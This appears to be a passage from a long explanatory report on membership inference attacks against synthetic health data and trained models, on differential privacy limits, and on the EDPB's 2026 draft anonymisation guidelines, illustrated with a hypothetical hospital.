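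Tests of the models themselves are improving too. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) checked whether a model gave the correct word an unusually high probability even when it predicted the wrong one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test found 14.0% of members without training any comparison models, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods.

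### Real records that appear only once

Because canaries are artificial and usually repeated, they may exaggerate the risk to a patient whose notes appear once. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, instead used real records and inserted each one a single time. They tested three ways of generating text on four datasets, with and without differential privacy, and compared unusual records with randomly chosen ones. The results for the unusual records were:

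| | Without differential privacy | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the best attack | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| True positive rate at a false positive rate of about 5% | 34% to 61% | Up to about 18% |

A leak therefore doesn't require repetition. Giving the attacker reference data or access to the generator mostly changed which attack worked best, not how much leaked. However, these are the best results from 32 ways of scoring a record, and a real attacker might not know in advance which one to use.

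Sun and colleagues found that differential privacy greatly reduced the average leak at every privacy budget they tried, but reduced it more for random records than for unusual ones. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leak.

The hospital could not have identified that tenth in advance. None of the record features that Sun and colleagues examined predicted exposure, and the most exposed records changed from one release to the next. The advice to aim attacks at people with rare characteristics has worked well for tables, but a hospital that tested only its most unusual notes could miss a patient whose notes look ordinary. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend testing each release separately.

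## What can a membership inference result prove, and what does differential privacy add?

The harm from a successful membership inference attack depends on the dataset. Membership of a disease register reveals a diagnosis, whereas a census covers nearly everyone, so learning that a neighbour is in it reveals almost nothing. The hospital's general patient table falls between these, because membership shows that the 34-year-old woman was an inpatient but not why.

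What a membership inference result proves also depends on what the attacker already knows. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of privacy experts to agree on how to measure privacy risks in synthetic data. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* describes two attacks on synthetic data about people with HIV. In the first, the attacker already knows that every target has HIV, so membership reveals nothing new about their status. In the second, the targets are young people in Ottawa in general, and a successful attack reveals that a target has HIV. Researchers often use the second attack to justify their tests but run the first. The panel recommends testing for membership only where the test's assumptions match the threat.

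Knowing that someone is in a dataset can also help an attacker infer other facts about them. In one example from the EDPB's 2026 draft, a chart shows diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows a man's year of birth and postcode, and knows that he is in the data, may be able to infer his diagnosis. In a related example, a research institute treats such data as safe partly because nobody likely to obtain it would know who was included. That reasoning would fail if an attacker could work out who was included from the data itself.

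### Is membership inference a linkability risk or an inference risk?

Ganev and De Cristofaro use membership inference as a proxy for linkability, whereas the EDPB treats it as inference in its 2024 opinion on AI models and in the 2026 draft. Under its "No Inference" criterion, the draft notes that membership may be a first step towards other inferences and may itself be revealing. In its example, an attacker works out that Alex's data was used to produce a dataset about a rowing club, and so learns that Alex belongs to the club.

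Health researchers have used other categories. *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* treats membership disclosure as a form of identity disclosure. A review, *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, calls the two closely related but notes that knowing someone was in the dataset need not identify their record, although identifying their record does show that they were in it. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) finds existing tests for singling out and linkability largely redundant, because the harm they point to is learning an unknown attribute.

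Under the EDPB's draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it concerns an identifiable person, relies on the data being tested and is liable to affect that person's rights or interests. Inferring that someone is in the HIV dataset would clearly qualify, but inferring that someone is in a census might not, unless it helped the attacker to infer something else. Treating every successful attack as a linkability failure would miss this difference, so the EDPB's choice to class membership attacks under inference seems better.

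### How likely is it that a flagged person is a member?

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that a flagged person is really a member depends on how many of the people tested were members to begin with:

| | Half are members | One in a hundred is a member |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Members flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 10 of 100 |
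| Non-members flagged | 50 of 5,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | About 91% | About 9% |

The attack is equally good in both columns, since a flag multiplies the odds of membership by ten in each, which is the ratio of the two rates. Researchers usually test equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first column, but the second column describes an attacker who searches a region of 800,000 people for the hospital's 8,000 patients.

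Some attackers start with more information. If the woman's former employer knows that she spent two months in one of two similar hospitals, the chance that it was this one starts at about 50%, and a flag raises it to 91%. The hospital therefore can't rely on the 9% figure without considering who might receive the table.

Under the EDPB's draft, an attack is effective if its results are close enough, and give enough confidence in the circumstances, for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently, even without certainty. In one of the draft's examples, an attack on a company's data correctly infers one employee's salary, but the attacker can only guess whose it is. The EDPB does not count this as a violation. An attack seems much more likely to count as effective if 91% of the people it flags are members than if 9% are, but the draft does not set a threshold.

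### What does a failed attack show?

A failed attack shows that one method, using certain information, did not expose the people it targeted. Suppose the hospital attacks 100 randomly chosen patients and exposes none of them. If 3% of all its patients were vulnerable to that attack, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The result is therefore compatible with about 240 of the 8,000 patients being vulnerable, and a stronger attack might expose more.

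Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data*, argue that people too often treat membership inference results as conclusive. They accept negative results as informative but provisional. They also searched papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data combined statements about privacy with a formal guarantee or an attack test. The search relied on automated rules and did not judge whether any of the data was unsafe.

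Zhao and colleagues propose that anyone who presents synthetic data as private should state which attacker they assume, which risks they have not addressed and what evidence they have. For the hospital, a suitable claim might be that an attacker with one synthetic table and similar records from another hospital exposed none of the 100 patients tested, and that nobody tested an attacker with access to the model. Readers can check this claim, though it is much narrower than "the data is anonymous".

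### Tests can overstate or understate the risk

The strongest tests give the attacker similar records and knowledge of the generator, which a real attacker may lack. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022) reported in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* that they knew of no real-world membership attack on synthetic data.

Testers can also underestimate the risk by assuming that the attacker knows every column of the target's record. They often call this the worst case, but in a simulation by Pilgram and colleagues, the estimated risk fell on average as the attacker used more columns, possibly because irrelevant columns make an informative match harder to detect. Finding the true worst case would mean trying every combination of columns. The hospital's six-column table has only 63 combinations, but a table with 30 columns has more than a billion.

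The panel also advises against testing only people who look vulnerable, such as members of minorities. GovTech Singapore, by contrast, advises targeting people with rare characteristics. The panel reasons that nobody can know who is most exposed without first measuring everyone, which fits the finding that unusual wording did not predict which synthetic notes leaked. But the most powerful attacks are too slow to run on every patient. A hospital could run a faster attack on everyone, then use the slow ones on the patients the first attack exposes most and on obvious outliers such as the 34-year-old woman.

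### Where the 0.2 threshold comes from

The best-known proposal for an acceptable level of membership risk, El Emam's limit of 0.2, comes from health data research.

Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, tested equal numbers of members and non-members. They measured precision, the share of flagged people who really are members, at a cut-off that catches at least half of the members. Their score is:

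Score = (precision − 0.5) × 2

They considered a score below 0.2 very low risk. At such a score, up to 60% of the people an attacker flags could be members, compared with 50% for guessing.

El Emam and colleagues cited this precedent for their own limit of 0.2, but they measure something else. They use the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (another name for the true positive rate). They compare it with the F1 score of an attacker who ignores the synthetic data and claims that everyone is a member. If the original dataset covers a share *p* of the population, the formulas are:

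Baseline = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

Score = (F1 − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

The baseline corrects a problem that El Emam and colleagues demonstrated. A test with equal numbers of members and non-members can substantially misstate an attacker's F1 score unless the original dataset covers half the population. The tester should instead use the proportion of members that an attacker would face.

But a score of 0.2 means different things on the two scales. Suppose half the people tested are members, and an attack has 60% precision and 50% recall. It scores exactly 0.2 on the first scale, which is the limit, but about −0.36 on the second, well below the limit.

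The risk from an attack that identifies 40 of 4,000 members with certainty and only guesses about the rest would also count as acceptable on both scales. The attack would score about 0.005 on the first. Its score on the second would be strongly negative if the attacker flagged only those 40 people, because recall would be 1%. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not the worst case.

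They applied their score to seven cancer trials, and all seven were below 0.2. The lowest score, −1.42, came from a trial of 773 patients, in a population that they put at 1,310. An attacker who claimed that everyone in this population had taken part would have been right 59% of the time, and using the synthetic data would only have made matters worse. The score correctly shows that the synthetic data added no risk, but a patient might not find that reassuring. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), an earlier version of the expert panel's work, makes the same point: the risk can be high from the patient's perspective even if the release does not increase it. (Replica Analytics, a company that employed all three authors, partly funded the study.)

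Other researchers have since relied on the number. For example, *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* calls its privacy risks acceptable because they fall below the "suggested 0.2 threshold in the literature". Pilgram and colleagues asked their expert panel about the threshold, and the median answer was 3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It was the only one of the eleven final statements that the panel did not endorse, even though El Emam co-authored the study.

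Any single number of this kind would be difficult to adopt in law. The same attack can leave an attacker 91% sure that a person's data was used in training in one case and 9% sure in another. Even at the same level of certainty, learning that someone's data was used can reveal an HIV diagnosis or almost nothing, depending on the dataset.

### Can someone prove that a model used their data?

The hospital can train models with and without the woman's record to measure how often an attack flags her by mistake. She might instead suspect that a company trained a model on her record and want to prove it in court. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes this kind of dispute about a real model from an organisation's own audit before release.

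*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the attacks do not provide sound evidence in the second situation. To convince a judge, the woman would have to show that the attack would rarely flag her record if the company had not trained on it. Measuring this requires many versions of the model trained without her record. She has only the finished model, does not know what else it was trained on, and could not afford to retrain a large model.

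Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find problems with each:

- **Data created after the model was trained.** The model cannot have seen it, but it differs in other ways. A news article from 2023 mentions events that one from 2016 could not, so a model may find the older article more familiar without having trained on it.
- **Data from just before and just after the training cut-off.** This reduces the differences but covers only a short period. The developer may also have collected that kind of data much earlier, in which case none of it was used.
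- **Unpublished alternatives, such as earlier drafts.** Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on her books would still find "Harry Potter" more familiar, because other websites discuss him.

Attacks also often flag non-members who closely resemble a member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. If the company had trained on the record of another woman in her thirties with the same disorder, an attack might flag the 34-year-old even if her own record was not used. The company could cast doubt on the result by showing the judge how often this happens.

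Zhang and colleagues describe three sounder methods. The first is to plant a random code in the data before anyone collects it. Suppose a hospital picks one of 1,000 possible codes at random and adds it to the records it sends to a vendor. The hospital later ranks all 1,000 codes by how strongly the vendor's model's output suggests that it trained on them. If the model never trained on the planted code, that code is equally likely to land at any rank, so its chance of being in the top ten is at most 1%. The second method is to hide a statistical watermark in text. The third is to make the model reproduce a long passage that it could hardly have produced by chance. A match would be less convincing for a row with six columns, which a generator might produce by luck.

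This objection does not weaken the hospital's own tests, because Zhang and colleagues accept that researchers can measure false positives when they control the training data. The woman also does not need such proof to dispute that a model is anonymous, because the controller must demonstrate that it is, and an authority can ask for the training records.

### How differential privacy limits the attack

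Differential privacy limits even attacks that nobody has tried, and its formal definition shows by how much. The definition compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. Call them D, which includes the woman, and D′, which does not. A training algorithm A, which involves some randomness, satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

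The inequality means that the probability of any group of outcomes with her record included is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ (delta). Here e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Any attack amounts to a rule that flags the woman for some outputs and not for others. Let S be the outputs for which it flags her. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, because her record is in the data. The probability on the right is the false positive rate, because it is not. So:

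True positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, a budget of 1 allows a true positive rate of at most about 2.7%. With a budget of 5, e^ε is about 148, so this formula gives a limit of 148%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the outputs for which the attack does *not* flag her gives a second limit:

True positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false positive rate − δ) ÷ e^ε

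For a budget of 5, this comes to 99.3%. Taking the lower of the two limits each time, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% could achieve at most:

| Privacy budget (ε) | True positive rate | Chance that a flagged person is a member, if half are | The same, if one in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99% | 50% |

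These are ceilings, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. They hold however much synthetic data is drawn from the model, but retraining raises them because it uses the original records again. If the hospital trained a new model each year with a budget of 1, a patient whose record was in all five would have a total budget of 5, and the ceiling would rise from 2.7% to 99.3%. It would rise by the same amount for a patient with five rows in the table if the guarantee covered only single rows.

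The allowance δ also matters, because a program that publishes one patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition even with a budget of zero. The program could be written to publish only the 34-year-old woman's record. Zhao and colleagues warn that the failures δ permits can fall on rare and minority records. A hospital should therefore make δ very small, or use the stricter form of differential privacy in which δ is zero.

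### Which budgets are small enough?

Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that properly applied differential privacy can reduce all three risks named in the 2014 European opinion enough for models and their synthetic data to count as anonymous in appropriate contexts. But they report that there is no agreed safe privacy budget, and that many deployments use one between 1 and 20. Pilgram and colleagues found academic papers that describe budgets below 3 as low or below 10 as acceptable, while budgets used in government and industry ranged from 0.1 to more than 18.

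At the upper end of that range, the formal guarantee barely limits what an attacker can infer about membership. The noise may still defeat known attacks, as it largely did in the tests on synthetic text, but the evidence for this comes from the tests, not the guarantee. Pilgram's panel therefore recommends testing differentially private synthetic data like any other synthetic data, unless the budget is close to zero. When a hospital tells an authority that it used differential privacy, the most important number to include is the budget.

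### What protection costs small groups

A strict privacy budget hides the 34-year-old woman's disorder from researchers as well as attackers, but it limits the influence of larger groups less. With a budget of 0.1, one patient's data can make any outcome at most 1.1 times as likely. Ten patients' data can make it up to 2.7 times as likely, and a hundred patients' data up to about 22,000 times. Researchers could therefore still learn about a disorder that hundreds of patients share, but very little about one that affects only a few.

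The loss of accuracy therefore falls unevenly. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite research showing that differential privacy distorted US census counts more for small and minority communities, which raised concerns about misrepresentation and unfair funding. They add that current methods may not produce useful results for highly sensitive data such as genomes, where a very strict privacy budget seems appropriate. A larger budget would make the data more useful to these groups but weaken the guarantee for the people most exposed to attack.

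### Using attacks to check the software

Faulty software can undo the differential privacy guarantee, as it did in the two early generators that Stadler and colleagues tested. Ganev and De Cristofaro warn that even well-reviewed libraries can contain subtle errors. They report that experts advise organisations to use public, vetted libraries instead of writing their own.

Membership inference can expose such errors, because an attack that beats the limit shows that the promised budget is wrong. Rearranging the first limit gives the smallest budget consistent with an attack's results:

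ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a vendor promises a budget of 1, and the hospital's attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The real budget must then be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The two faulty generators had a promised budget of 0.1, but the tester identified the membership of two patients correctly more than 95% of the time. If the errors were split evenly between members and non-members, the real budget was at least 2.9.

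The hospital would need enough trials to trust these rates. In 100 trials without the target's record, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm, and by chance there could easily have been none or three. If the attack's true positive rate were only 2%, the formula would give a minimum of 0.7. A program that kept to the promised budget of 1 could produce that result, but so could a faulty program whose leak this attack did not detect, so the hospital would still need someone to review the code.

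## Do the 2026 draft European guidelines judge the data or the model?

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 still judge the data. The EDPB uses the term "given data" for whatever an organisation wants to treat as anonymous, and sets three criteria that this data must meet. But to apply one of them, a hospital may have to rerun the process that produced its synthetic table without one patient's record, which comes close to testing the generative model.

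The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB said it would publish the replies. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted a final version or published any replies about synthetic data. The final version could take a long time, since the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on when organisations may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data, went out for consultation in October 2024 and became final only on 10 November 2026. An organisation that found a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion before the new anonymisation guidelines came out is not expected to repeat its assessment.

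### Three criteria, and what follows a failure

The criteria update the three risks in the 2014 opinion. For No Linkage, the table uses the summary in McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*:

| Criterion | When data meets it |
|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | It contains no unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single person |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link it to another dataset about the same person |
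| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it |

An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must rely on the given data, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and be something nobody could have learned from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

This makes the third criterion much narrower than the 2014 version, which, read literally, covered ordinary statistical knowledge. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and the bank infers that a new applicant is a poor risk. The inference is personal data about the applicant, but the loan records can still meet the criterion because she was never in them.

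The first criterion is still awkward to apply to synthetic data, because a unique row may not describe a real person. The EDPB says that an organisation can generally test this criterion by looking only at the dataset itself. But the hospital needs the original records, or evidence about how the model behaves, to tell such a row from a near copy of the 34-year-old woman's record.

The EDPB considers data that meets all three criteria safely anonymous. If the data fails one, the organisation has to continue the analysis, because the legal test is whether someone could identify a person, and a unique or linkable record does not always make that possible. For example, a second dataset might match a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Several people share those details, so the match alone identifies nobody. If the second dataset also contains a name, the match identifies someone.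 In less obvious cases, the organisation tests the combined data against the three criteria again.

Failing No Inference seems harder to overcome, because a specific and meaningful inference already concerns an identifiable person and relies on the given data. Little is left to analyse except who could draw that inference.

### Two ways to run the assessment

The EDPB lets organisations choose how to account for differences between recipients. Suppose a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that the five on one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

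Under the simplified approach, the company ignores who has access to which information. The published total is not anonymous because the inference is possible. Under the contextual approach, the company considers each possible recipient separately. The total is not anonymous for employees who can read the internal report, but it can be anonymous for outsiders who cannot, provided they have no other way to get the missing figures.

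The EDPB describes the contextual approach as the full legal test, and warns that an organisation using it may wrongly conclude that data is anonymous because it does not know what some recipient can do. The simplified approach risks wrongly treating anonymous data as personal. It is not a stricter legal standard, so a patient could not prove that a synthetic table is personal data by showing that the hospital failed it. According to White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*, Gwendal Le Grand, deputy head of the EDPB's secretariat, said that organisations can combine the two approaches. They might start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one only if they find a possible attack.

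The choice could decide the outcome when a hospital sends one table to a research institute, because the institute's staff may know nothing about individual patients. It matters much less when a table is published online, where the woman's former employer could download it.

### Running the process again without one patient

Suppose someone who knows the woman's age, district and diagnosis can infer from the synthetic table that she stayed for about two months. The hospital has to establish whether that inference depends on her record or on what anyone could learn about her disorder.

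Ideally, the EDPB would have the hospital trace how the inference is drawn. This is easy for the sixth engineer's salary, which takes one subtraction to work out, but rarely possible for a neural network. When the hospital can't trace the inference, it can compare two versions of the given data, one produced from the original dataset and one produced without the woman's record. If the inference works only with the first version, it relies on her record, and the table relates to her.

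A footnote gives the argument in symbols. D is the original dataset, D′ is a copy without any data about the person, A is the anonymisation process, and S is the property that someone wants to infer. If the inference about S works in the same way from A(D′) as from A(D), it cannot depend on the person's data, because D′ contains none.

For the hospital, D has 8,000 patients and D′ has 7,999. A covers everything from training the model to drawing the table. Both steps involve chance, so two tables could differ even if the woman's record had no influence. To separate her influence from chance, the hospital could produce 100 tables each way, training a new model every time. It might find:

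| Inference | Possible from tables made with the person's record | Possible from tables made without it |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, 34, stayed more than 50 nights | 62 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| A man, 71, stayed 7 to 12 nights | 81 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Someone can draw the inference about the man more often, but they could draw it just as often if he had never been a patient. The inference about the woman nearly always depends on her record. An employer could treat her differently because of that inference, so a table that supports it would violate the criterion.

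The EDPB describes the clear outcomes, where the inference works equally well with or without the person's record, or only with it. Cases such as 90 tables against 60 fall in between. Another footnote helps somewhat by requiring the data to lead to a significantly different belief about the person, "on which an action could turn". An insurer that would charge the same premium at 60% certainty as at 90% has arguably learned nothing that matters. The EDPB gives no figure for how large the difference must be.

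Computing time is also a problem here. If training takes ten minutes, retraining the model once without each of the 8,000 patients would take about eight weeks on one machine. Doing this 100 times for each patient would take about 15 years.

The comparison can also miss inferences that depend on a relative's record. Suppose the woman's sister had the same inherited disorder, lived in the same district and was also a patient. The inference about the woman might still be possible after her record was removed, because her sister's record supports it. The comparison would not reveal this problem, although the hospital could not fairly call the inference knowledge about the population at large, by which the EDPB means a large group described by extrapolating from a sample, not by collecting information on each member. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) makes a related point about genomic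 data. Even if relatives never receive a dataset, someone else may use their genetic information to identify a person in it.

If the hospital has deleted the original records, it cannot run the comparison. The EDPB then allows a rebuttable presumption that the inference did not rely on the given data, if the hospital can demonstrate that general knowledge would have been enough to make it. For example, the hospital might cite medical studies in which patients with the disorder typically stay for two months. Those studies would be weaker support if the inference from the synthetic table was a stay of exactly 61 nights.

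### A close relative of two familiar tests

A membership inference test is the EDPB's comparison applied to one inference, that the woman's record was in the original dataset. In the test, a coin toss decides whether her record goes into the training data. The true positive rate is the share of tables made with her record from which an attacker infers that it was included. The false positive rate is the share of tables made without her record from which the attacker infers the same thing.

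Inferring that someone is in the data, as in the rowing club example, violates the criterion only if the inference could affect that person.

The threshold for that may be fairly low, because elsewhere in the draft the EDPB requires only a concrete possibility that someone can treat the person differently. Learning that the woman was an inpatient would probably be enough, since an employer might treat her differently because of it.

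Differential privacy also compares the results of a process with and without one person:

| | Membership inference test | Differential privacy | The EDPB's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | An attacker's guesses about membership | The probability of every possible output | One inference about one person |
| Whom it covers | The people tested | Everyone in the data | The person concerned, though the data must protect everyone |
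| Must the result affect the person? | No | No | Yes |
| How much difference it allows | The tester decides | The privacy budget sets a limit | Enough to change an action, with no figure |

With a strict privacy budget, the hospital could therefore answer the EDPB's question for every patient and every inference without retraining. If an inference about the woman is possible from 3% of tables made without her record, a budget of 0.1 means it is possible from at most about 3.3% of tables made with her record, assuming a negligible δ. A budget of 5 would allow as much as 99%, so the hospital would still have to test.

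The guarantee must also cover whole people and not just single rows, because the EDPB's comparison removes all of a person's data.

### Two identical tables can get different verdicts

On this point the draft judges the data, because the comparison becomes relevant only once someone has drawn an inference from the given data. In the invented results, 38 of the 100 tables made with the woman's record do not support the inference about her. If the hospital released one of those, there would be no inference to compare, and the table could pass. A test of the model would still show that it exposes her most of the time.

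How the data were produced can still change the result. Two identical synthetic tables could each contain a row that matches the woman's record, one because the model memorised her record and the other by chance, from a model trained without it. That row can make the first table violate No Inference, but not the second, because there it appeared without her data. An assessor therefore cannot distinguish the two cases by examining the tables alone.

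The EDPB says inferences may also use information about the anonymisation process. If the hospital published its generation method, a reader might know how often such models copy rare patients, and so could judge how likely a row that resembles one is to be a copy.

The draft is best read as judging the data, though it sometimes requires evidence about the process that generated them. This is less strict than Ganev and De Cristofaro's proposal, because a hospital can pass with one harmless table even if the model that generated it leaks information about its training data. But the draft requires more than similarity metrics can provide, because they do not show whether a particular patient's record caused an inference.

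### Synthetic data and AI models in the same paragraph

The EDPB addresses synthetic data directly in a short passage on inference. It groups synthetic data with AI models, since both represent correlations between elements of the original information instead of the information itself. Someone who knows some facts about a person can query either one to obtain new facts. For a synthetic table, this might mean filtering for women in their thirties from the coastal district and reading the diagnosis. If the result is specific and meaningful, the data fails the No Inference criterion.

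This grouping treats synthetic data as a kind of aggregate, even though a synthetic table looks like a list of individual records. That fits most of its rows, which summarise patterns among many patients. The grouping also makes the third criterion the most important. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) concludes the same for aggregate outputs and trained models, and calls for technical validation of re-identification tests under the draft.

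A hospital could read too much into the grouping. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB says many attacks are less effective against aggregates, but the example it gives is statistical indicators such as averages. A synthetic table with 8,000 rows and six columns can contain far more detail than an average. If one of its rows reproduces the woman's record, the hospital cannot avoid the first criterion by calling the table an aggregate.

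### When the given data is a model

The same passage implies that a model can itself be the given data, as it would be if the hospital sent its generative model to researchers. The first two criteria would have little to apply to, because a model's parameters are not arranged as records. For No Inference, A would now cover only the training, and the hospital would compare a model trained with the woman's record to one trained without it.

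The researchers would decide how many tables to draw, so releasing a harmless one would no longer help the hospital. If 62% of a model's tables supported the inference about the woman, the chance that at least one of three tables would support it would be about 95%. The researchers could also request only patients like her. If the model is treated as the given data, the EDPB's comparison becomes very nearly the model-level assessment that Ganev and De Cristofaro want.

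The given data is harder to identify when researchers can only query the model through an interface. The hospital could assess the model, its answers or each downloaded table. In *Non-Personal Data Is Not One Thing*, a post on the draft, Mark Leiser proposes tying any claim to a particular version of the model and a defined interface, because a model update or a new output filter can change what leaks. He treats the fact that data is synthetic as "provenance rather than proof". Under his proposal, a hospital that retrained its model would need new tests, even if the product kept its name.

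### One exposed patient and one lucky guess

Two parts of the draft seem to conflict. A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and the EDPB says an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. Yet in Example 20, the EDPB does not count one correctly inferred salary as a violation, because the attacker can only guess whose it is.

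The two are compatible if exposure depends on what the attacker can know. Suppose an attacker guesses a diagnosis for each of the hospital's 8,000 patients and does no better than general knowledge would allow, except that the woman's record leads to the right answer for her. The hospital can see this because it holds the original records, but to the attacker all the guesses look equally doubtful. If the attack also produced a confidence score for each guess, and hers was far higher than the rest, the attacker could pick her out, and one such patient would be enough for the whole table to fail.

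A hospital should therefore use a strict cut-off in a membership test to measure how many correct guesses an attacker could recognise in advance.

Example 20 also accepts a narrow form of an argument that the Hamburg authority made in 2024, that outsiders can rarely confirm whether a language model has reproduced real training data. The EDPB's version applies only if the attacker has no other way to tell which result is right, and access to the model can provide one. A near copy of the woman's record in a single table is one row among 8,000, and a reader may have no reason to think it describes a real person. A researcher who keeps querying the model would see the same 61-night patient recur, so the near copy could count against the model even if it does not count against the table.

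An attack might flag ten patients as having a stigmatised illness and be right about only one. An employer who rejected all ten would still harm all of them, including the nine without the illness. The EDPB asks whether the confidence is high enough "in the circumstances at hand" to treat people differently, so this attack could count as successful. Another leak might also make it possible to check a guess that nobody can check today. The EDPB recommends safety margins for such changes in what recipients can do.

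### Support and criticism of the contextual approach

Lawyers have given the draft a qualified welcome. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls the EDPB's approach cautious but the framework more structured and practical than before. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* calls it helpful that data can be anonymous for a recipient while remaining personal for the sender, but "heavily caveated" for companies that process data on another's behalf. The caveat affects many synthetic data vendors, because if a vendor generates a table on a hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability to identify patients determines whether the table is personal data for the vendor too.

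Leiser supports the draft guidelines, with reservations. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, he praises the distinction between learning about a population and leaking facts about someone in the original data, and describes the criteria as "warning lights, not a guillotine". He thinks synthetic data should be neither presumed anonymous nor treated as personal merely because it came from personal records.

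His criticisms are mostly practical. The EDPB does not tell organisations when to use differential privacy or synthetic data, or how often to reassess. Its list of possible attackers, which runs from neighbours to foreign intelligence agencies, could lead organisations to assume the worst case when they are meant to assess the context. He also thinks the EDPB gives too little weight to contracts, audits and access controls. He proposes a rebuttable presumption of anonymity, limited to defined recipients and purposes, for organisations that use recognised methods, documented tests and independent audits. A hospital would welcome that, but someone would first have to decide which tests to recognise and what results are good enough.

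Privacy groups are more suspicious of judging data according to who receives it. According to Leiser's *Context Is Not a Loophole*, noyb argued that there is "very little room" to exempt pseudonymised data from the GDPR, and read *EDPS v SRB* as limited to its facts. These objections concerned the Digital Omnibus and the judgment, not this draft. Leiser replies that the rule on processors stops controllers from escaping the GDPR by outsourcing. He adds that if anonymisation brings no legal benefit, organisations may keep using detailed personal data instead of producing safer versions.

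A dispute over Google's search data shows how far a contextual judgement can differ from a technical test. The European Commission was drafting measures that would require Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In comments sent on 5 May 2026, Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, called the board's views "highly contextual" and warned that the measures might not be enough to achieve anonymisation in other cases. In *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, Rijo (2026) quotes a lawyer who saw a conflict with the EDPB's own guidance. According to Rijo, the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data that it considered highly unique.

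*Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) then applied the draft's three criteria to the Commission's measures and reported that the data failed all of them. About 44% of search records were unique, and the researchers linked dozens of records into detailed profiles, including people's movements. Their attacks were simple, could be automated, and did not target anyone in particular. Because the records were real people's searches, isolating and linking them was enough to expose those people. With a fully synthetic table, researchers would usually also have to show that a match came from someone's record and not from chance, and they would need the hospital's cooperation to do that.
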